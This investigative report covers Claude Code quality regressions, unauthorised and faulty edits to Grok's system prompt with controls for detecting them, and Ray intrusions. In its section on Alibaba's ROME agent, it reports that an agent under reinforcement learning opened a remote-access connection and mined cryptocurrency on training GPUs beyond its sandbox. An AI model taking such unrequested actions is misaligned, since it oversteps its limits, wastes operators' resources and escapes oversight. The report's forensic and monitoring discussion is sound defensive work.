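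Engineers normally look at examples of failure to find a cause, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers could not read many of the conversations that would have helped them identify or reproduce the bugs. Such rules would also slow an investigation of suspected tampering. The company responded partly by running evaluations continuously on the live systems, where engineers can read everything because the prompts are their own. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

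### Two decisions and a bug in March and April 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 were mainly about Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer and sends requests to the model through the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users saw a dialog about the change and could switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

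On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to how Claude Code handles old reasoning. The program normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, so the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, a bug made the program delete it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users saw it repeat itself and forget things.

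The bug also interfered with caching, in which the servers keep a recent conversation in memory so that the next request takes less computation. The shortened conversation no longer matched the stored one, so the servers had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. The line asked for at most 25 words between tool calls (steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file) and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, staff ran a wider range of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation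 showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points from a success rate of 80%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,800 tasks in each group, according to the formula above.

The lower effort and the prompt line were deliberate product decisions, and the bug came from an attempt to save time and cost. Users who suspected that someone had weakened Claude on purpose were therefore partly right about March. According to Anthropic, they were wrong about the motive and about the model itself, which had not changed. The prompt line had also gone through weeks of testing, unlike prompt edits that bypass review.

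| Change | Began | Ended | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed from 4 September | Bug, made worse by a routine change |
| Nonsensical tokens from TPU servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Wrong setting |
| Likeliest tokens lost on TPUs | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Compiler bug that a code change exposed |
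| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Product decision |
| Old reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Bug in a cost-saving change |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Product decision |

Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer (its serving system) were unaffected. The 2025 faults were in those parts and took weeks to find. The company does not explain how it ruled them out so quickly, but it could have checked its list of recent deployments or compared the servers' outputs with a stored reference. This narrowed the search to Claude Code and related products, but Anthropic, which began looking into reports in early March, did not remove the last of the three causes until 20 April.

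The reasoning bug passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short test would never reach. It also depended partly on how separate systems interacted, so a reviewer who saw only one body of code could easily miss it. Anthropic later ran its AI review tool on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

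Many of the Anthropic staff who use Claude Code every day were using a different build from the public's. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since said more staff will use the exact public build and it will release risky changes gradually.

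### An outside audit of session logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub on 2 April 2026. The complaint used 6,852 log files that Claude Code had stored on the user's own machine, containing 234,760 tool calls, to measure what Claude did before it changed a file. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the full text of the complaint.

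| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Unlike complaints, counts like these don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. A model that edits code without reading it first tends to break things, just as an engineer does. Laurenzo concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering.

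The audit was less successful at finding a cause. It attributed the decline to a cut in the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, as the work got worse. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that only the display had changed, and that Claude still reasoned as before when the text was hidden. He suggested two other causes: the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March, and "adaptive thinking", a mode introduced on 9 February in which Opus 4.6 decides for itself how long to reason. The default effort was lowered within days of the reasoning being hidden, so the audit may have detected a real decline but attributed it to the wrong change.

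The timing of the fall in reading does not fit Anthropic's account well either. Most of the fall came before the first change on Anthropic's list. Claude was down to 2.8 reads per edit by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before that change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) does find that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes. Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's list leaves out, is a possible explanation for the earlier fall. A new model might also work differently from the old one.

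There are good reasons to be cautious about the audit. The logs come from a few related projects, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. The workload also grew, from one to three concurrent sessions in February to ten or more in March. One of the audit's most striking numbers, a rise from zero to 173 in attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility, comes from a script that the user wrote only after the behaviour had appeared, so it could hardly have counted anything before then.

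The audit also tested the popular theory that Claude reasons less when demand is high. Vanik estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature field in the logs, which had tracked the real length closely while both were visible. After 8 March the estimate was lower in the evening and at night than during US working hours, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The audit still treated the larger hourly swings as a sign of rationing, but some hourly figures are based on small samples, as few as 13 at one in the morning.

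### Complaints as a signal

Anthropic had some reason to doubt the early complaints. The Decoder describes a similar wave in 2024, when the company investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model or the software that ran it. Willison notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic says that in both later episodes, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

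Some of the evidence in 2026 was wrong. On 12 April a benchmark called BridgeBench reported that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy, and many people took this as proof that the model had been secretly weakened. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test had six tasks and the later one had 30 (VentureBeat, 2026). On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. The claim was a false positive, although Claude Code had been getting worse in those weeks.

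Regular outside measurements have the same sample-size problem. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day and counts a change as significant only if it reaches 4.8 points over 350 tasks, or 2.3 points over 1,400. The word limits of April 2026 lasted four days, or 200 tasks, for which the threshold would be about six points, so the tracker would probably have missed a three-point drop. In an online discussion of daily testing in January 2026, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault that Anthropic had introduced on the 26th and removed on the 28th. In the same discussion, a co-author of the benchmark advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

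The most useful complaints were specific, such as reports of Thai characters in an English answer. Those characters are a fault regardless of the user's perception, and they suggest a problem in the step where the software picks tokens. In both episodes Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults. A general complaint that Claude has become stupid gives an engineer little to test, but a sudden and lasting rise in such complaints is a reason to list every change from the preceding weeks, including changes to traffic.

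Many users did not believe Anthropic's explanations. In September 2025 the company stated in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. A blogger replied "Maybe" in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) and complained that the company had explained itself only after OpenAI's chief executive drew attention to the problem.

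The distrust was stronger in 2026. Anthropic at first defended the lower effort as a response to users who thought Claude consumed too many tokens. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny denied the company had watered the model down. One user told Cherny about losing roughly a day's work before learning of the new default. Others had trouble even at the highest effort setting, which a lower default could not explain, though the reasoning bug might. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers felt "gaslit" by the time the company published its full account. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the account came about seven weeks after the first change.

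Anthropic was short of computing power. On 26 March, the day it shipped the reasoning bug, it tightened usage limits at peak hours, citing growing demand. It told Axios that the change in effort had nothing to do with such constraints (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell from Claude's behaviour whether this is true, because a model that reasons less is both faster for the user and cheaper for the company. Only internal records of the decision could show which benefit mattered more.

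In its April account, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and promised within about a day to make it visible. If those answers also succeeded 20 percentage points less often, an operator comparing overall averages would need about 700 million requests in each group to detect the change. A researcher who tested only questions about AI development would need far fewer, but would first have to suspect that answers on that topic were affected.

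## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

In February, May and July 2025, changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made it give slanted, irrelevant or antisemitic answers. People use Grok on its own website and on X, where anyone can tag it in a public thread and get a public reply. xAI blamed a single employee in February, an "unauthorized modification" in May and a faulty update in July. The company says that a harmful edit to Grok's prompt bypassed review altogether, whereas the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 passed weeks of testing before they did harm.

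### The three incidents

In February a user of X known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instructions for Grok 3. They included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had pushed it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, and dated updates in The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) suggest this had happened by 23 February. The line affected only a narrow set of answers, and users apparently found it by reading the prompt, which xAI did not hide.

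The May edit was much more conspicuous. For several hours on Wednesday 14 May, people who tagged Grok received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes such replies to questions about a baseball player's salary, the renaming of HBO Max and cuts to Medicaid. Users and journalists posted screenshots, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

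VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. Grok's replies to users attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", and a reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci included the purported inserted text. Neither is good evidence, because a chatbot can invent such details or pick them up from posts about the incident.

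On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought discarded instructions back into use. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find the instructions responsible, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code. They blamed three: not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. With these in place, Grok tended to echo extremist posts already in the thread.

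xAI says the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot. That puts the end at about 3 PM on 8 July, at least three hours after staff noticed the problem, although Engadget reports that the replies stopped in the evening.

xAI describes a faulty change, and its wording suggests that the change was approved. It calls the change an update and does not mention anyone evading review, but it does not name an approver.

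Some press accounts put more weight on an instruction that xAI had openly adopted. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the weekend of 4 July the company added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts followed, and xAI then withdrew that prompt. On 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, so it presumably did not consider the line the main cause. Both sets of instructions may have contributed to the posts.

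| Incident | How long the change was live | Missing from xAI's public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Unknown; xAI reversed it soon after users pointed it out | When the line went in; who added it |
| May | Several hours | Who made the edit; its text; how that person got around review; when xAI reversed it |
| July | 16 hours | Who approved the update; why discarded instructions were still in the code |

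### Why the May edit was easy to see

Because the system prompt applies to every conversation, people could notice the same remark in answers about baseball and Medicaid without using statistics. Those conversations had nothing in common except the system that produced the answers. The remarks also started suddenly, which narrows the possible causes. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media pointed to the prompt because editing it changes a bot's output so quickly.

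Bringing one subject into unrelated answers does not prove that someone edited a model's prompt. Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration Anthropic released in 2024, brought the Golden Gate Bridge into unrelated answers because Anthropic had amplified the model's internal representation of the bridge. An investigator still has to read the live prompt to find out whether it was changed.

A more careful editor would have limited the inserted instruction to questions about South Africa, for example by telling Grok to present attacks on South African farmers as racially motivated only when someone asked about the country. People asking about baseball would then have noticed nothing. People asking about South Africa would have received a fluent, relevant answer, with no reason to suspect it unless they knew what Grok had written the week before. The February instruction was already limited to its subject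 in this way, and it was discovered through its wording rather than its effect on Grok's answers.

The New York Times measured how far short edits to Grok's instructions can shift its political answers. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the prompts that xAI had in force on different dates. When asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok gave no verdict under the 16 May prompt but named the left under a July prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

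xAI itself appears to have made these edits deliberately. The reporters could test them because they had the text. Finding a hidden edit would have required statistical monitoring of the live service's answers over time.

### Controls on prompt changes

Under two-person review, one employee proposes a change and another must approve it before it reaches users. This would have given someone a chance to reject February's line. In May someone got around an existing review process, which suggests that the live system accepted a prompt without checking for approval. In a stricter design, the servers reject any prompt that lacks approval. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) offers a way to do this by attaching a cryptographic signature to each prompt. The signature is a number calculated from the text and a secret key, and it becomes invalid if anyone alters the text. If the author and the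 reviewer both had to sign, and the servers checked both signatures, one employee could not install a prompt alone unless they were an administrator with the right to switch off the check.

Review might not have stopped the July update. A code change brought back the old instructions, and a reviewer who saw only that code might never have seen the resulting prompt. Reviewers need to see the full text the model will receive, before and after the change.

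**A change log** records who changed what, when and with whose approval. It is useful in an investigation only if the person who made the change could not edit it, and the people who can change a live prompt may also administer the logs. The operator can send each entry at once to a separate system with different administrators. It can also chain the entries together with hashes, which are checksums designed so that nobody can practically construct a second text with the same value. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous hash:

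hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry. An administrator could recalculate all 61 hashes, so the operator must also keep a copy of the latest hash where that administrator can't reach it.

Log entries should use a single time standard. xAI gave the time of the May edit as 3:15 AM "PST" (Pacific standard time), but California was on daylight time. If that label was correct, the edit happened at 4:15 AM local time. An investigator who searches the wrong hour of login records could miss the session.

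**Comparing the live prompt with the approved copy** detects a change even if nobody logged it. Every minute or so, a monitoring program hashes the prompt the servers are using and compares the result with the hash of the approved version. Changing a single character changes the hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed system for checking AI agents before they act, includes this comparison. In tests it stopped every attack that replaced the system prompt, as expected, since a replaced prompt cannot match the approved hash. With no defence, only 27% of the attacks failed, because the model refused to follow the new instructions. An intruder who can also replace the approved hash would defeat the check.

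The program should copy the prompt at the last step before the model, because the stored file may not match what the model receives. An attacker can edit the prompt in the memory of a running process and leave the file intact. In July, too, the stored prompt may have been in order while other code added to it. At the last step, the text also contains the user's post and other material that varies with each request, so the program has to separate out the fixed instructions and treat any extra ones as a mismatch.

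To detect changes made outside the release process, software can check each change to the live prompt against the approved releases and alert the staff on duty if none has the same text. In May, such an alert could have gone off within minutes of the edit. A well-meant emergency fix would also trigger the alert, so somebody would still have to find out what happened. None of these controls would have flagged July's instruction about politically incorrect claims, because xAI had adopted it openly.

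### What xAI promised and what it did

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Publishing Grok's instructions was useful at first. Fortune (2025) reports that when users complained in early July that Grok's answers had moved to the political right, Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed this to a change in its instructions. xAI also published some of its later fixes, including an instruction to Grok 4 not to trust what other people had written online about its identity, which Willison (2025) quotes. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, and found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta.

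xAI then seems to have stopped updating its published prompts. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the last update to the prompt collection was dated 18 November 2025. xAI changed Grok's prompt several times in July 2025 alone, so it is unlikely to have left it unchanged for ten months. The company included the system prompt when it released the code of Grok Build, its programming agent. But Willison found the whole codebase in a single commit (one recorded change), so readers could not see earlier versions of the prompt.

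Grok's behaviour on the web did change after that last update. Scarso, Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. In late November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 72 on the web. In February 2026, 13 of 15 web runs gave 0, while the same model still averaged 75 through the API. The researchers do not know why. A new prompt, a safety filter or a malfunction could have caused the change, and the result concerns a single question.

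There is less evidence about the other two promises. The July update went live less than two months after xAI promised extra checks, and stayed live for 16 hours. If the monitoring team was already working, it did not prevent a long exposure. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* mentions that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. It is unclear whether the team still exists in 2026, or whether the checks remained in place after the acquisition.

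Even a complete and current collection of published prompts would not prove which prompt is running. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that one line xAI blamed in July, about not being afraid to offend, does not appear in the history of its published prompts. By xAI's account, the bot ran for 16 hours with this instruction, which nobody could have found on GitHub. xAI updated the collection by hand at the time, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. This would prevent xAI from forgetting to publish a prompt, but someone could still alter the live prompt after the copy was published.

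Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn its instructions. Grok 4 Heavy sometimes failed to show its prompt, which looked like secrecy, but Willison later added that a display fault might explain the failure. He also noted that when Heavy did produce a prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

### Whether the May edit was really unauthorised

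xAI sets the rules for changing Grok's prompt, investigated the May edit itself and published only its conclusion. Outsiders therefore have to take the word "unauthorized" on trust. Platformer points out that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, and a journalist asked Grok whether he was the rogue employee. No public evidence shows that he or any other manager ordered the edit.

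In July 2025 American lawmakers complained that xAI had also blamed other replies on unauthorised modifications. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) cites one such reply from May, in which Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. xAI had described the South Africa edit as calling for a specific response on one political topic, and this does not obviously account for the Holocaust reply.

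The explanation was embarrassing for xAI because it meant that someone could get around the review of a public product. This makes it only somewhat more believable, because admitting that the company had approved the edit would have been worse. xAI's account of the July incident, when the replies were more offensive, did not blame an unauthorised change, which also counts in the company's favour.

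Internal records could settle much of the dispute. An outside auditor would need a log that the account's owner could not alter, showing the edit's exact text, its time and the account that made it. The auditor would also need that night's release records and the written rules in force on 14 May, including who was allowed to waive review. If the records contain neither an approval nor a waiver, the edit broke the company's rules.

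A manager could still have asked for the edit in conversation, so the auditor would have to read staff messages and interview the person who made the edit. If the chief executive had told an engineer to skip review, the edit would have been authorised only if xAI's rules allowed him to waive review. If they did, xAI's statement that the edit was unauthorised would be false. If xAI had no written rule on this, the auditor could learn from the records who ordered the edit, but not whether it was authorised.

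## Firewall alerts from training servers: Alibaba's ROME and the Ray intrusions

The suspects at ByteDance and xAI were employees, but a research team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had more possible causes to consider when a firewall reported suspicious traffic from its training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, and later concluded that the traffic came from an AI agent. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do large amounts of calculation to earn digital money. Outsiders have also mined cryptocurrency on AI servers, after breaking into those that run Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work over many computers.

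### What the ROME team noticed

The agent, ROME, is an open model that uses software tools to carry out programming and other tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report, describes the incident in a few paragraphs. The developers trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt (called an episode), and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep them from affecting other systems.

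The team met urgently early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the company's internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The training curves had shown no earlier sign of a problem. The team considered two ordinary explanations: badly configured controls on outbound traffic and a break-in from outside.

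The violations recurred intermittently over several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and training episode records. The odd traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. In the logs of those episodes, the team saw the agent start the steps that led to the traffic.

According to the report, the agent had opened a connection through which an outside computer could have controlled the server, and had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for any task. The report also describes sandbox software that limits each sandbox's network access, but does not explain whether those limits were in force at the time. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team later tightened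 its restrictions and changed the training.

*Let It Flow* doesn't give dates, the number of alerts or affected runs, or the time from the first alert to the diagnosis. It also doesn't identify the tasks, reproduce the logs, or report whether the mining earned anything. The team analysed its logs statistically but published only the categories of unsafe behaviour, without counts. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* dates the report's release to 31 December 2025, so the incident presumably happened that year.

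### Later doubts

The story reached the press in March 2026. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from Axios. An X user named FutureLab2025 then posted a different version of events. A commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted it as Alibaba's follow-up, but nothing in the discussion confirms that FutureLab2025 speaks for the company.

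| Point | *Let It Flow* | Post on X attributed to Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Did not ask for mining | A security audit of a server with abnormal processor use |
| Mining | Took GPU capacity away from training | The model simulated a miner to create a suspicious process |
| Reach | Beyond the intended sandbox, to an outside computer | Inside a strictly isolated sandbox, with no outside effect |
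| Detection | Firewall alerts that staff first took for a conventional incident | Safety monitoring caught it immediately |

The two accounts may describe different episodes, but if they describe the same one, at least one of them is wrong. In the version on X, the model was investigating abnormal processor use. That would make its behaviour much less strange, because cryptocurrency mining is an obvious possible cause.

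It is also uncertain which model acted. The LessWrong discussion points out that the report describes the incident in its part on preparing training data. At that stage, other models may have been solving tasks to produce examples for ROME to learn from. But the report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which would suggest that ROME itself acted.

There is even less evidence about the agent's motive. The LessWrong post claims that the agent decided money would help with its task, and Live Science describes the mining as a way to get a higher reward. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" and gives no evidence that they raised the score or that the agent had any plan for the money.

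In *sfv's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, a commenter suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The commenter argues that the remote connection would be nearly useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. Tampered packages are a known way into AI systems, and malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, are a related one. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency, CNCERT, that such skills can trick users into running mining software.

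The report's description of the logs would also fit an agent that installed a malicious package, since the agent's own action would then have led to the mining traffic. One participant in the first discussion doubted that competent researchers could read the logs and miss this, while another found it easy to believe. The commands and the downloaded files would probably settle the question, but the team has not published them.

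### The break-ins at Ray clusters

Ray accepts jobs through a web dashboard, and in the versions that attackers exploited, anyone who could reach the dashboard could run a program on the cluster without logging in. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, regards this as a design feature because operators are supposed to keep Ray on a protected network, but many put it on the open internet. Many security scanners did not report the flaw because Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability. GitLab's advisory on the flaw now links to Ray's instructions for token authentication, so newer versions seem to offer a form of login.

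Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* describes the first known campaign. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest, but much of its evidence is concrete. Ray keeps a history of the jobs it has run, so the researchers could read the attackers' commands on exposed dashboards. They also found active connections to mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the proceeds. When 59 antivirus engines scanned one of the attackers' scripts, none flagged it.

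The oldest remote-control session in these histories dates from 5 September 2023. According to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, the first miner the researchers noticed was installed on 21 February 2024, and Oligo disclosed the campaign on 26 March. That is 203 days after the oldest session, slightly less than the "at least 7 months" that Oligo claims for some machines. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, gives the same start and end months but takes them from Oligo. These dates cover the whole campaign, and intruders may have been in a typical cluster for a much shorter time.

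Oligo's researchers found a second campaign in early November 2025, when they looked into Ray again after noticing it in customers' systems. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the campaign may have been active since September 2024, about 14 months earlier. The attackers fetched their programs from an account on a code-hosting site. The site removed the account on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers were using an account on another site. The article reports more than 230,000 servers exposed to the internet, including some decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, but nobody has published a count of the compromised servers.

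In both campaigns, an outside security company discovered the intrusions months after the first traces appeared. Some operators may have found miners themselves without reporting it publicly.

There is also no evidence that the intruders altered a model. Oligo warns that they could have, and it found stolen password data and exposed keys for model repositories. An operator who finds a miner should also check the weights and code, because the same access would have been enough to change them.

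### Signals from the network and the chips

A server that only trains a model normally communicates with a short list of machines, such as storage and the other servers in the cluster. A connection from it to an unfamiliar outside address is therefore more suspicious than one from an office laptop. Training an agent weakens this signal, because the agent may need to download packages or visit websites. In the 2025 campaign, the miners also encrypted their traffic and sent it through the port that secure websites use. A firewall can still record the destination and volume of such traffic, and how long the connection lasts.

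Alibaba Cloud advises customers who receive a mining alert to look first for unknown programs that use a lot of processor time and for suspicious network connections. But heavy processor use is normal on a training server. The attackers in 2025 also gave their programs names that resembled ordinary system processes. They often requested only about 60% of the processors, although some compromised clusters showed 99% use.

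GPU readings can be misleading as well. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a cluster where Ray's dashboard reported 0% GPU use although programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. They concluded that a miner was running without appearing on the dashboard. The mismatch alone is weak evidence, because a researcher who leaves a model loaded in an open session also occupies memory without computing anything. Power consumption is a better test, because an idle GPU uses little power even when its memory is full, while a mining GPU uses a lot.

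The attackers also shut down legitimate jobs to free capacity, so a job that ends for no apparent reason can be another sign of mining. Tian admitted doing much the same to another intern's program at ByteDance.

### Outsider, agent or employee

| Observation | Most likely source | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The job came from an unknown outside address and matches no staff login | Outsider | An employee connecting from elsewhere |
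| The same mining account appears at unrelated organisations | Outsider | An agent or employee installed the outsider's package |
| Traffic continues while no agent is running | Outsider or employee | A program that an agent left behind |
| Traffic occurs on different machines, but only during agent episodes | Agent | A package or task file that all the episodes load |
| The mining command first appears in the agent's own output | Agent | A hidden instruction in something the agent read |
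| A staff account started the job through the usual scheduler | Employee | A stolen account |

A miner needs an account to receive its earnings, and that account can help show who started it. Oligo found an attacker's username in the commands on a compromised machine and looked it up in the mining pool's public ranking, where it ranked 148th of 3,216. *Let It Flow* does not mention an account. If the ROME miner had paid into an account that criminals were already using elsewhere, a malicious package or an intruder would be the better explanation. A meaningless placeholder copied from a manual would suggest that the agent wrote the command itself, since nobody would have profited.

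### How to match firewall alerts with training logs

An investigator first has to make sure that the two logs use the same time. Even if the servers synchronise their clocks over the network, one log may use local time, and another may record the end of an event instead of its start. A simple check is to open a harmless test connection from a sandbox at a known time and see what time the firewall records for it. *Let It Flow* mentions that the stage in which agents attempt tasks can last hundreds of seconds, so if the clocks differ by five minutes, an alert could easily be matched to the wrong episode.

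The logs also need a shared job identifier. A firewall typically records a network address, whereas a training log records a run and an episode. Many sandboxes may share one address, so the operator has to record which sandbox used which address and port at each moment. Otherwise, an investigator can trace the traffic to a server but not to the episode that produced it. The operator has to start keeping this record before an incident, because the software may delete a sandbox as soon as its episode ends.

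The next step is to group the alerts into bursts. A program that retries a blocked address every second can cause 200 alerts in a few minutes. These are one event, and counting them as 200 would make any match look far stronger than it is. The investigator might treat alerts from the same sandbox as one burst until ten minutes pass without another. Separate bursts can still have the same cause. The attackers' software in the 2025 Ray campaign contacted its source every 15 minutes, so one infection could have produced a long series of bursts.

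Then the investigator asks how often the bursts would fall inside tool-running episodes by pure chance. If such episodes fill a fraction f of the time, and n independent bursts have nothing to do with them, the chance that all the bursts fall inside is

p = fⁿ

Suppose eight bursts all fall inside the episodes, and let p be the chance of that match if bursts and episodes are unrelated. If the episodes fill 10% of the time, p is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million, and coincidence is not a serious explanation. If they fill 90% of the time, p is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the match is almost no evidence of a link. p is not the chance that the agent is innocent in either case.

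Running many sandboxes at once raises f quickly. Suppose 20 sandboxes share one address and each runs tools 15% of the time, independently of the others. At least one is then running a tool 96% of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰), and there is a 73% chance that eight unrelated bursts would all coincide with some tool use. If the job identifier links each burst to one sandbox, f is 15% again and the chance falls to about 1 in 4 million. Alibaba's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and *Let It Flow* does not explain how the team linked a connection to a single episode. The commands in the episode logs are therefore stronger evidence than the matching times.

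Daily routines can also produce a false match. If agents run mostly in working hours and a dishonest employee mines during the same hours, the two will coincide more often than the formula predicts. To allow for this, the investigator can shift the firewall log by one day, then two, and so on, and count the matches each time. If the shifted logs match nearly as well as the real one, the timing is only weak evidence that the agent was involved.

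Even a perfect match shows only where an action came from, not who intended it. An intruder in a sandbox can act there only while the sandbox exists, so the intruder's traffic would also always fall inside the episode. So would traffic caused by a malicious package that the agent installs, or by an instruction that an employee hides in the task.

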